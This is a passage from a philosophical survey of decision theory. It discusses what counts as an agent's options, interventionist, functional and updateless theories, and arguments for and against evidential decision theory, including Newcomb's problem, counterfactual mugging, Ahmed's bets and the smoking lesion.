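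External obstacles can also prevent decisions. Hedden borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon monitors an agent's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. A twin with the same mental states but no demon can make that decision and she can't, which violates Hedden's third condition. Hedden saves his account by restricting the cases it covers, replying that the demands of rationality don't apply to an agent whose capacities a demon is disrupting.

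Another candidate for the options is trying to do something. Holguín and Lederman (2022), in *Trying without fail*, argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, so an attempt to try can't fail in the way that an attempt to ford a creek can. Pollock holds that an agent may be unable even to try, and that no action can be performed infallibly. The two positions are compatible, because some people may be unable to try to try even if everyone who does so succeeds. Pollock's solution is to apply the standard formula to conditional policies instead of ordinary acts.

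Schwarz thinks it is nearly right to treat decisions as the options, but that ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse. In an example he takes from Jeffrey, an experienced marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman is choosing among thousands of slightly different positions, and "I decide to shoot at the target" describes his decision whichever one he chooses. Describing the exact forces in his joints would distinguish these decisions, but he couldn't tell whether he had made the one described. If somebody offered him a prize for deciding on one exact configuration, he wouldn't be irrational for failing to win it.

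Jeffrey responded by representing an option as a set of probabilities. A robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz asks how the robot could work out that this is one of its options, since the probabilities change as soon as it learns that the floor is slippery. He proposes to give each internal state that can initiate action, such as a motor command, its own label in the agent's probability function. The label doesn't describe anything. The agent learns by experience what tends to happen when she chooses it, and when she chooses it she becomes certain only of the label.

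Schwarz acknowledges that this changes little in practice. "Eat a berry from the shrub" is usually an adequate label for an option, because the exact way of picking the berry hardly matters and the far-fetched possibilities the label excludes wouldn't change the recommendation. Still, the proposal shows how little an option can include if it must be something that a decision alone can settle.

### Acts as interventions

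The dispute between V and U may itself be a dispute about options. Glymour and Meek (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the debate is misplaced. They say the disagreement is about whether the agent conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about.

Their argument uses causal models, which are diagrams of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, which breaks its connection with its usual causes. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates this with a disease that is less common among people who take a certain substance. If this is because health-conscious people both take the substance and exercise more, then learning that someone takes it lowers the probability that she is ill. Assigning people to take it in an experiment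 would remove the correlation.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition is a common cause of her choice and the prediction. The probability of the million is 0.99 conditional on the ordinary event of her taking one box. If we condition instead on an intervention that makes her take one box, the probability stays at its unconditional value, p. The evidential formula then gives $990,000 for the event, which is V(one box), and p × $1,000,000 for the intervention, which is U(one box). Evidential and causal decision theorists can therefore use the same E and disagree about what belongs in O. Thalos (2014) similarly argues in *Diagnostic Preliminaries to Applying a Decision Theory* that EDT and CDT differ over the "degrees of freedom" in a decision situation.

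Schwarz objects, first, that there may be no intervention available. If the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and the predictor errs only because it can't observe that disposition perfectly, then nothing outside the model can change the choice independently. A robot in this position would still have a decision to make. Second, an intervention in the technical sense need not be something the agent does. A random electromagnetic fluctuation in her muscles would qualify, but she has no control over it.

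The third objection, which Schwarz credits to Reuben Stern, is the most damaging. Let I be an intervention on the agent's act and O a good outcome that the act does nothing to produce. She is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On the first, I and O each have a chance of 0.9, and on the second they each have a chance of 0.1. On both hypotheses they are independent. Her overall probability for O is 0.5, but learning that I occurs makes the first hypothesis 90% likely, so

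P(O|I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she conditions on the intervention, she will treat it as a reason to expect O, even though she is certain that it has no influence on O. To avoid this, she must follow Lewis's rule for U, calculating the act's expected utility under each causal hypothesis and weighting the results by her unconditional credences in the hypotheses. Schwarz argues that once she does this, she no longer needs to treat her acts as interventions. Redescribing the options therefore gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, but it can't replace the causal definition of E in general.

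### One decision made in two places

The proposals so far all concern what a single person does on a single occasion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a theory with much larger options. They begin with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other. They know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

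| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. Whatever probability the agent assigns to her twin cooperating, U is $1,000 higher for defecting, so CDT recommends defecting. If she is certain that they will make the same choice, V is $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating.

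Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. She and her twin run the same algorithm. If its output is "cooperate", both cooperate, and if its output is "defect", both defect. Two of the table's four cells disappear:

| Output of the shared algorithm | Agent receives |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 |
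| Defect | $1,000 |

FDT therefore agrees with EDT here, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working and one shows that 6288 + 1048 = 7336, the other will show the same, though neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and distinguish it from causation and mere correlation. It holds between the twins, and between an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her, so FDT also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't hold between her choice and a disease that happens to be more common among people who choose as she does.

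The example also shows that the recommended choice depends on O. A causalist evaluates each option by holding fixed whatever the option does not affect. If the option is the agent's own act, she holds the twin's choice fixed and defects. If the option is the output of the algorithm that both of them run, it also determines the twin's choice, and the same rule leads her to cooperate. Sylvester Kollin has argued that theories with such different options can't be compared by their payoffs.

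### Policies and earlier probabilities

A policy covers different situations as well as different copies of the agent, because it assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. This matters in counterfactual mugging, the standard example. A predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. The agent knows that the coin has landed tails and must decide whether to pay.

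Paying now costs her $100 and gets her nothing, so both V and U favour refusing. Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. A theory is updateless if it evaluates policies by the agent's earlier probabilities and does not revise the ranking after observations. An updateless agent pays.

She has reason to pay only if she departs from ordinary decision theory in two ways, by ranking policies instead of single acts and by using her earlier probabilities instead of her present ones. If she ranks policies but uses her present probabilities, heads has a probability of 0, so the paying policy is worth −$100 and she refuses. If she uses her earlier probabilities but ranks single acts by V, paying is again worth −$100, because the coin must have landed tails given that she hands over $100. If she ranks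 policies by her earlier probabilities, the paying policy is worth $4,950.

An updateless agent can still act on what it learns. Suppose the sailor can have an infallible surveyor inspect the boat before she decides. By her earlier probabilities, the policy of sailing if the boat is sound and staying at home if it isn't has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, against 110 for sailing regardless. If the surveyor finds rot, she stays at home under the best policy, as she would if she used her revised credences. The two methods lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging because what the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails.

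An updateless agent takes the action prescribed by the policy that is best according to her earlier probabilities. She differs from a resolute agent, who keeps to a plan she has already made, because she need not have precommitted to anything or even thought about the problem before the coin landed.

### Three choices, or more

These theories vary in several ways at once. In a conversation that Rob Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arranges them in a grid of three choices, each with two answers:

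| What the theory must settle | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to evaluate an option | By conditional probabilities | By causal or counterfactual reasoning |
| What the agent identifies with | A physical object | An algorithm |
| Which information to use | Everything she now knows (updateful) | An earlier state of belief (updateless) |

Ordinary EDT and CDT differ only in the first row. Both treat the agent as a physical object and use everything she knows. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes the second answer in the other two rows. FDT is harder to place. Garrabrant considers the second row central to it. Bensinger reports that FDT was also meant to be updateless and to leave the first row open, though the FDT paper mostly explains it in causal terms. Abram Demski, Garrabrant's colleague, says that FDT may or may not be updateless. Timeless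 decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, takes the algorithmic view but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

Demski divides the second row, which expands the grid from eight cells to twelve. An agent can now evaluate the act of one instance of herself, the act of all her instances together, or a whole policy. He separates the last two because people can grasp one without the other. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the contents depend on what the agent would do if she saw the million. Someone who thinks of herself as choosing for all her instances may handle the original problem well and still be confused by the variant, because the predictor is responding to her policy. Demski also points out that an agent can't choose her whole algorithm. She controls at most the mapping from inputs to outputs that it implements.

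The third row does not fit neatly into the instruction to choose the option in O with the highest E(A). Counterfactual mugging shows that it isn't part of O, since the same two policies are worth −$100 and $0 by one set of probabilities and $4,950 and $0 by another. It could count as part of E, because a rule for computing an expectation is incomplete until it specifies a probability function. But someone can settle on conditional probabilities, or on causal ones, without deciding whether to use her present credences or earlier ones. It is clearer to treat the standpoint as a third blank:

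Choose the option A in the set O with the highest E(A), computed from the probabilities P.

Specifying P is a particular problem for updateless theories. Demski asks which prior an agent should use, and how much of her information she should set aside. He doubts that realistic agents have a single prior, and suggests that they may have only a series of partly coherent states of belief. In counterfactual mugging, the moment before the coin toss is an obvious standpoint from which to evaluate policies. Most decisions have no such obvious standpoint, and an agent might favour a policy from an earlier standpoint but reject it from a later one.

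### How far control extends

Nearly everyone agrees that an option must be in some sense up to the agent. Schwarz contrasts someone who has fallen out of a helicopter with a hiker at a junction. The first person's beliefs and desires don't affect whether she hits the ground, but the hiker's do affect which way she turns. He thinks this kind of control is enough for decision theory, even if earlier events determine what the hiker will do. List (2024) argues in *Decision theory presupposes free will* that the theory makes sense only if agents can choose freely between alternative possibilities. Whether he and Schwarz disagree depends on what counts as a possible alternative.

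Determinism causes a more specific problem. If the past and the laws of nature fix whether an agent will raise her arm, then one of her two options is incompatible with facts she can't affect, and she doesn't know which. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes that she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. He argues that she should then follow EDT on the assumption that the facts determine her action and CDT on the assumption that they don't, and average the two assessments, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. On his view, her beliefs about control help to determine E as well as O.

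Hedden can reject the updateless agent's options on the ground that an agent must control her options. If she can choose only among her present decisions, she can't choose what she would have done before the coin landed. She can decide now to follow the paying policy, but given her present credences, that decision costs her $100. An updateless theorist has to say that the agent may rank policies by the credences she had before the coin landed. That doesn't follow from her still being able to carry out the policy's instruction for tails.

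The outputs of algorithms are harder to exclude. When the agent in the twin case decides to cooperate, she makes it true both that she cooperates and that her algorithm outputs "cooperate". If deciding can make her certain of the first, it can also make her certain of the second, provided she knows she is running the algorithm. A causalist could therefore accept the output as an option and still hold the twin's choice fixed, on the ground that nothing in one room affects the other. The causalist and FDT would then disagree about what varies with an option, and so about E. The same disagreement can appear in different parts of the recipe, as with the relabelled columns in Newcomb's problem.

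In either description, FDT needs an account of which other decisions count as instances of the agent's own. An exact twin is the easy case. Nick Beckstead, another participant in the conversation, asked how a voter could estimate the number of extra votes her candidate would receive if she voted, including the votes of people sufficiently like her. Demski answered that he would consider how strongly her decision correlates with theirs, and how much the correlation changes if she sets aside some of what she knows, which usually increases it a lot. The number of votes her option includes therefore depends on conditional probabilities and on which knowledge she sets aside. He added that this would seldom affect how anyone votes, because very few people's votes depend on such considerations, and that such a person should mostly act as though she were casting only her own vote.

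## What is the case for the evidential definition?

Suppose an agent's options are ordinary acts, such as taking one box or taking both. She still needs a way to score them. Defenders of EDT give several reasons for scoring them by V. The simplest is that an act's V is how much utility the agent expects given that she performs it.

### What to expect from an act

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rational agent chooses the option that she expects to turn out best if she takes it.
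2. How well she expects option A to turn out is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is if she takes A.
3. How probable she thinks an outcome is if she takes A is its probability conditional on A.
4. Therefore, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest V.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's own credences give an expectation of $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both. A two-boxer can't dispute either figure, so she seems to be choosing the option she herself expects to turn out worse.

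*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reaches the same conclusion from Jeffrey's theory. Since V(A) is the desirability of A, under EDT an agent should do the most desirable thing she can. A causalist has to say that a rational agent sometimes does something less desirable than she could have, which sounds odd.

Causalists reply that "if she takes A" is ambiguous, as it is in Pettigrew's argument, and can mean either "on learning that she takes A" or "as a result of taking A". On the first meaning, the third premise is true, but causalists reject the first premise because they don't think agents should choose by what they would expect on learning of their choice. On the second meaning, causalists accept the first premise and reject the third. The argument therefore doesn't derive V from premises that both sides accept.

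Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, writes U in a way that makes this easier to see. Let g(A) be how good things would be if the agent took A. Its value depends on which possible world she is in, so she may not know it. Then:

V(A) = her expectation of u, given A

U(A) = her expectation of g(A)

An agent who computes U uses her actual credences. In Newcomb's problem, g(both boxes) is $1,001,000 in worlds where the opaque box is full and $1,000 in worlds where it is empty. U(both boxes) is the average of these two amounts, weighted by her present credences about whether the box is full. So an agent who uses her own credences need not arrive at V.

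Gallow adds that causalists can learn from their own choices like anyone else. A two-boxer who notices what she is about to do should become nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, and she may be very disappointed. But she still thinks that taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more than taking one.

He illustrates the difference with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always contain the same amount of money. A very reliable predictor put $100 in each box if it predicted that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 in each if it predicted Righty. If she is certain the prediction is right, V is $100 for Lefty and $10 for Righty. If q is her credence that she will take Lefty, U is 100q + 10(1 − q) for both boxes, so CDT gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

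Most people feel that she should take Lefty. Gallow thinks this feeling is an illusion of control. As she leans towards Lefty, she becomes more confident that there is $100 in the boxes, and this feels like putting the money there. He suggests imagining that she is choosing between paying $80 for Lefty and taking Righty for free, while a friend can see into the boxes. V is $20 for paying and $10 for not paying, so an evidentialist pays. The friend sees $100 in each box and watches her spend $80 for no benefit.

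*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. If a trusted friend had seen the contents, she would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice without hearing it. We use expected utility because we usually don't know which act is best in light of all the facts, but the causalist says that the agent does know in this case.

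An evidentialist can answer that the friend is comparing values of g. Nobody denies that g is higher for taking both boxes; the dispute is about whether an agent should maximise her expectation of g. That is a fair answer, but it requires the evidentialist to disregard advice that she knows she would get from somebody who is better informed and wants the same things.

Gallow thinks causalists should take account of some of the news an act provides. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, he distinguishes news that the agent's world is good from news that the act is in a position to make it better, and he thinks only the second kind can favour an act.

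The expectation argument depends on the view that a decision theory states what an agent is trying to maximise. Someone who regarded a decision theory as a method of choosing could agree that V correctly measures how much an agent expects if it takes an option, and still choose by a method that doesn't use V.

### Fewer ingredients

A different argument appeals to economy:

1. V requires only the agent's credences and utilities.
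2. U also requires information about what her options cause, or about what would happen if she took them.
3. Other things equal, the theory with fewer ingredients is better.
4. Therefore, other things equal, V is the better definition.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell thought the word "cause" so misleading that they should stop using it. Conditional probability, by contrast, can be defined in one line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey left causal relations out of his theory for the sake of economy, a reason that holds even if the concept of causation is sound.

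Disagreements among causalists show the problems the extra ingredient can cause. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, considers someone offered a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads, so that she would lose either $99 or $100 by taking it. Suppose that nobody flips the coin unless she bets, and that there is no fact about how it would have landed. Then neither "she would lose $99 if she bet" nor "she would lose $100 if she bet" is true. If she gives both statements probability 0, the earliest causal formula, which weights outcomes by the probabilities of such statements, gives the bet a value of 0, the same as refusing.

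Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by assuming only that there is a fact about what the chances would be. Howard Sobel and Joyce allowed for cases in which even the chances are indeterminate. An evidentialist can calculate that V for the bet is −$99.50 without taking a position on any of this.

Lewis conceded that the noncausal theory is "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical". He rejected it because he thought it gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem, where it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Economy favours a theory only if other things are equal, and Lewis thought they weren't. Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, similarly answers critics who call CDT superfluous by arguing that it does better than EDT at recommending correct choices. Ellery Eells, by contrast, argued that once an agent has reflected on her own beliefs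 and desires, V will favour the same options as U, which would make the causal apparatus unnecessary. If Eells is right, the economy argument is strong.

Causalists can also point out that people have beliefs about causation and use them when they deliberate. The student studies because she thinks it will help her pass. An evidentialist can accept this. A comment on Chris_Leong's *What is an evidential decision theory agent* notes that EDT often handles causal relationships correctly because conditional probabilities already reflect them. The student's 90% and 20% differ because she believes studying works. Her causal beliefs therefore affect V, even though its definition doesn't mention causation.

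Unlike CDT, however, EDT requires an agent to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deciding between them, because the definition of P(S|A) has P(A) in the denominator. Isaac Levi thought this was impossible because an agent can't predict an act while deliberating about it. If he is right, V is undefined during deliberation, when the agent needs it. Joyce replied that a deliberating agent can assign such probabilities, but that CDT doesn't require her to.

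Economy is a virtue both in a definition of the agent's goal and in a method of choosing, so the argument from economy applies whichever of them a decision theory provides. Ease of calculation matters only in a method. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts it in favour of EDT that an agent can compute V from outcomes alone. Suppose she can have £10 for certain or flip a coin for £20 or nothing, and that nobody flips the coin if she takes the £10. She would struggle to find states for the columns of a table, but she can multiply each outcome's utility by its probability given the act. The textbook gives a matching formula for U, which uses the probabilities of what would happen if she acted, so calculation can be just as easy in CDT.

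### Dividing up the states

V also has a mathematical property that the simplest formula for U lacks. If we divide the possibilities into any set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive states Z, then

V(A) = Σ P(Z|A) V(A and Z)

and the total is always the same. This is called partition invariance, a partition being a way of dividing the possibilities. It supports the following argument:

1. An option's score should not depend on how somebody chooses to divide the possibilities.
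2. V is the same on every division.
3. The causal formula Σ P(S) u(A,S) gives different scores on different divisions.
4. Therefore, V is the better definition.

In Newcomb's problem, the option that the causal formula favours depends on how the states are divided. If the states are "full" and "empty", the formula favours taking both boxes by $1,000. If they are "predicted correctly" and "predicted wrongly", it favours taking one box by $979,000. On either division, V is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

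Lewis noticed that some divisions are even less useful. Suppose an agent can enter one of two raffles for the same prize, with a 90% chance of winning the first and a 10% chance of winning the second. If the states are "she wins" and "she doesn't", each has a single unconditional probability. The causal formula uses the same probabilities for both raffles, so it gives them the same score.

So CDT needs a privileged division, and causalists have offered two. Lewis's states, as Gallow explains them, specify what the chance of each outcome would be for every option the agent might take. For Skyrms, a state is a complete specification of the causally relevant factors that the agent can't influence when she decides. Skyrms first works out an option's expected utility within each state K, using conditional probabilities for whatever she can influence, and then averages the results:

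U(A) = Σ P(K) [Σ P(C|A and K) u(A, C and K)]

Here the Cs are the things she can influence. In Newcomb's problem, Skyrms's states are the two possible contents of the opaque box. Lewis's states are "one box would get her $1,000,000 and both would get her $1,001,000" and "one box would get her nothing and both would get her $1,000". The two sets of states divide the possibilities in the same way. Both accounts exclude "predicted correctly" as a state.

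Gallow proves that the two divisions give the same U even if one is finer than the other, provided that both determine the chances of outcomes given each option and that the agent has no information about the future that bypasses those chances. So in ordinary cases a causalist doesn't have to choose between Lewis and Skyrms.

Other causalists reject the third premise by changing the formula. They replace P(S) with the probability that S would hold if the agent took A. Let p be her credence that the predictor predicted one-boxing. If she took one box, the prediction would be correct with probability p, and if she took both, it would be correct with probability 1 − p. On the division that caused the trouble, the scores are now

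U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000

and taking both boxes is again better by $1,000. The encyclopedia describes formulas by Sobel, Joyce and Paul Weirich that achieve partition invariance in related ways.

Partition invariance therefore isn't unique to EDT. A commenter in the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* argues that the difference between the two causal approaches is cosmetic. To apply CDT, an agent must separate what her act affects from what it doesn't, and she can do this either by choosing a partition or by specifying what would happen if she acted. V still differs from both approaches because it achieves invariance without this information. The economy argument already makes this point, so partition invariance adds little to it.

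This argument depends on reading a decision theory as a statement of what to maximise. A goal has to be a single quantity, so a formula that gives the same option several scores does not yet specify a goal. A method for choosing, by contrast, could include a rule about which columns to draw. Lewis and Skyrms made such a rule part of the definition of U, which makes U a single quantity too.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

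The arguments so far are about the form of the two definitions. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has argued that CDT also gives bad advice in cases where the causalist's own principles create problems. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, adapts two of Ahmed's cases and derives a general result from them.

Let L be the proposition that certain deterministic laws of nature hold without exception. If L is true, the complete state of the world at any time determines what happens at every other time. In the first case, an agent's evidence favours L, and she cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods. She endorses L by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She is certain that her choice won't influence the laws or the distant past. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

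In the second case, she has the same credences and options but wants something different. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, implies that she raises her hand now. She would greatly like H to be true, and she would slightly prefer to keep her hand down:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep hand down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

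These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. H is about the world in 1900, which she can't influence, so the reasoning that favours taking both boxes also favours keeping her hand down.

Causalists tell agents to hold fixed whatever they can't influence. Suppose her credence in L is 0.8 and she holds that fixed. If L is true, H must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down. So the probability of H is at least 0.8 supposing she raises her hand, and at most 0.2 supposing she doesn't. In the second case, raising her hand is worth at least $800,000 and keeping it down at most $201,000. She should therefore raise her hand, which contradicts the causalist's dominance reasoning.

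Suppose instead that she holds her credence in H fixed at h. If she raises her hand, L can be true only if H is true, so the probability of L is at most h. If she keeps her hand down, L must be false whenever H is true, so the probability that L is false is at least h. In the first case, therefore, denying L scores at least as well as endorsing it, even though she thinks L is probably true.

She can't hold both fixed. If she did, her credence in L could be no higher than her credence in H, and no higher than her credence that H is false. At least one of those two credences is 0.5 or less, but her credence in L is above 0.5.

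Elga proves that no other treatment of the supposition will help. Write P_up and P_down for the agent's probabilities on the suppositions that she raises her hand and that she keeps it down. To favour endorsing L in the first case, a theory needs P_up(L) to be greater than P_down(not L). To favour keeping the hand down in the second case, however small the bonus for doing so, it needs P_down(H) to be at least P_up(H). But

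P_up(L) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not L)

which contradicts the first requirement. The proof covers every theory that scores an option by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it, provided that the theory uses the same kind of supposition in both cases. EDT and all the standard versions of CDT are theories of this kind.

An evidentialist can now argue as follows:

1. An agent should endorse the laws that she thinks are probably true.
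2. No theory of this kind can require that and also require her to keep her hand down in the case about the past.
3. EDT can require it, and evidentialists already reject the reasoning that favours keeping her hand down.
4. Therefore, the two cases are a problem for CDT and not for EDT.

If her choice gives no evidence about the laws, V is 0.8 for endorsing L and 0.2 for denying it. In the second case, V is higher for raising her hand, as it is for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

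Elga, who remains a causalist, describes several ways to resist the argument. Some philosophers reject the first premise. Adam Bales is sympathetic to the idea that, if determinism is true, an agent's present choice influences what the laws are. This is easier to accept on the view that laws merely summarise what happens. Others change the verdict in the case about the past. On one account of counterfactuals, if the agent had acted differently, the past would have been different but the laws would have been the same. A causal theory based on that account would tell her to raise her hand in both cases. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson exclude combinations of acts and causal hypotheses that the laws rule out. Kment thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, and he designed his theory to agree with CDT in the former and EDT in the latter.

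Joyce questions whether dominance reasoning applies to the bet on the past. A theory could also use more than one kind of supposition, so that an agent holds the laws fixed in the first case and the past fixed in the second, though Elga points out that it isn't clear what the agent should do in a case that combines the two. Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which doesn't score options by supposition, gives the causalist's preferred answer in both cases but faces counterexamples of its own.

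Gallow's reply concerns the related problem of foreknowledge. An oracle, whose prophecies are caused by the events she foresees, tells an agent that a fair coin will land tails. The agent can pay $50 for a ticket that returns $150 on heads. If she uses the coin's 50% chance of heads, buying has a U of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so she should buy a ticket she knows will lose. Gallow agrees that this would be terrible advice, but he blames the use of chances, because the chance of heads, given that she buys, isn't the probability that the coin would land heads if she bought. He concludes that most existing versions of CDT need revising, but that CDT itself doesn't.

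In another of his cases, one of two Christmas presents contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The oracle tells the agent that the toy is in whichever present she will put a sticker on. Many people think she should put the sticker on her own present. Gallow attributes this judgement to the same illusion of control that makes Lefty attractive, since a sticker can't change what is in a present.

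This diagnosis also applies to the bet on the past, where raising her hand would be evidence about 1900 but wouldn't change it. It doesn't help with the bet on the laws. Endorsing a theory she thinks is probably true involves no illusion of control, and a causalist who holds the past fixed still can't explain why the agent should endorse it. Ahmed's cases are therefore a real difficulty for standard CDT, but they are a weaker argument for EDT, because a theory like Kment's can agree with EDT about both bets and still recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

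Unlike the expectation argument, this argument doesn't depend on treating a decision theory as a statement of what to maximise. If betting against laws that are probably true is wrong, it is wrong whether the agent had a mistaken goal or used a bad method.

### Ideal reasoners

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant says he regards EDT as "obviously philosophically correct" in the way that Bayesianism is, meaning the view that an agent should have coherent probabilities and update them on evidence. He describes CDT as an uglier theory that gives the same answers in ideal conditions. He states this as an opinion, but it suggests an argument:

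1. For an ideal reasoner, V and U recommend the same options.
2. If two definitions recommend the same options, the simpler one is correct.
3. V is the simpler definition.
4. Therefore, EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner.

The first premise has some support. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger models an agent's deliberation about Newcomb's problem and argues that an adequate account of it includes processes that lead EDT to agree with CDT. On his account, a sophisticated agent learns enough from examining her own beliefs and desires that her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Demski thinks the result depends on the predictor. An agent who follows EDT will eventually learn to take both boxes if the predictor's predictions are no better than her own, and to take one box if they are better. He thinks a follower of CDT would learn the same,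 because no experiment could show her that her choice doesn't cause the prediction, but he admits that this relies on contentious assumptions about how she learns.

A causalist can accept the first premise and doubt the second. If V and U always agree for ideal reasoners, we can't tell from their recommendations which definition is correct. A causalist could say that ideal agents should maximise U, and that V happens to be a convenient way of finding the same option. The evidentialist's description has only the advantage of being simpler, and Lewis would reply that the full explanation is causal even when the simpler formula gives the right answer.

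Garrabrant's more specific claim is also about a different theory from the one Jeffrey defended. Garrabrant says he partially holds the view that "updateless-algorithm EDT" is correct for an ideal reasoner, so his claim supports the evidential answer in his grid only when combined with the algorithmic and updateless answers in the other two rows. It doesn't show that an agent choosing between single acts with her present credences should maximise V.

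He cautions, however, that real agents are embedded (part of the world they are reasoning about) and can't have the perfectly coherent probabilities of an ideal reasoner. If they reason as though they were ideal, he says, the result can be catastrophic. He thinks the structure of CDT makes it better suited to getting the right answer despite such flaws. He partially holds the view that causal reasoning is one of several tools that non-ideal agents use to approximate what an ideal evidential reasoner would do.

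Calling EDT correct while warning real agents against following it is consistent only if a decision theory can define a correct choice without being a procedure that every agent should follow. Demski calls this combination "Scott's Paradox" and expects better concepts to dissolve it. He thinks embedded agents should be able to get sound advice from a true ideal of rationality, and that existing ideals are very far from providing it.

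## Do the standard counterexamples defeat the evidential definition?

An ideal reasoner would know her own beliefs and desires perfectly. The best-known counterexample to EDT, the smoking lesion, concerns somebody who doesn't.

### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and often gives them cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke.

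Suppose smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −100. She knows that 20% of smokers get cancer, against 5% of people who abstain. If she uses these figures as her conditional probabilities, then

V(smoke) = 1 − 0.20 × 100 = −19

V(abstain) = −0.05 × 100 = −5

The evidentialist abstains and gives up a harmless pleasure. A causalist smokes, because U is 1 − 100c for smoking and −100c for abstaining, where c is her unconditional probability of cancer.

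As Gibbard and Harper pointed out, this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The lesion corresponds to a disposition to take both boxes, cancer to the empty box, and the pleasure of smoking to the extra $1,000. But some people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem think that abstaining from smoking is clearly a mistake, which makes the lesion case a bigger problem for EDT.

Eells's argument that self-knowledge makes V agree with U became known as the tickle defence. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and the agent can feel that urge, or "tickle", before she decides. Once she knows whether she has the urge, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so learning whether she smokes no longer changes the probability of cancer. The urge is then said to screen off smoking from cancer.

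Here is one way to fill in the figures. Let 80% of smokers and 5% of abstainers have the urge, and let 24% of people with the urge get cancer, against 4% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smokers as a group then have a cancer rate of 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%, and abstainers have a rate of 0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 4% = 5%, as before. An agent who notices the urge uses 24% for both options:

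V(smoke) = 1 − 24 = −23

V(abstain) = −24

Smoking wins by 1. If she notices that she has no urge, but would still enjoy smoking, it wins by −3 to −4.

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes this defence from a causalist's point of view. The urge lies on the causal path from the lesion to smoking, so an evidentialist who takes it into account is in effect controlling for a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. This is consistent with EDT, because she knows about the urge and EDT tells her to use everything she knows.

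The defence fails if the lesion can also influence her act in ways she doesn't notice, perhaps by weakening her resolve at the last moment. Among people who feel the same urge, those who smoke would then be more likely to have the lesion than those who resist. With these utilities, abstaining has a higher V than smoking whenever smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than one percentage point, given everything else the agent knows about herself.

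Eells objected that the problem is contrived, because the agent has to be unsure of her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, though they reject EDT, and they add that the statistics mislead her. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. The example therefore requires that the figures come from people who choose differently from her, and that she not know this. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon it.

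### What the tickle defence costs

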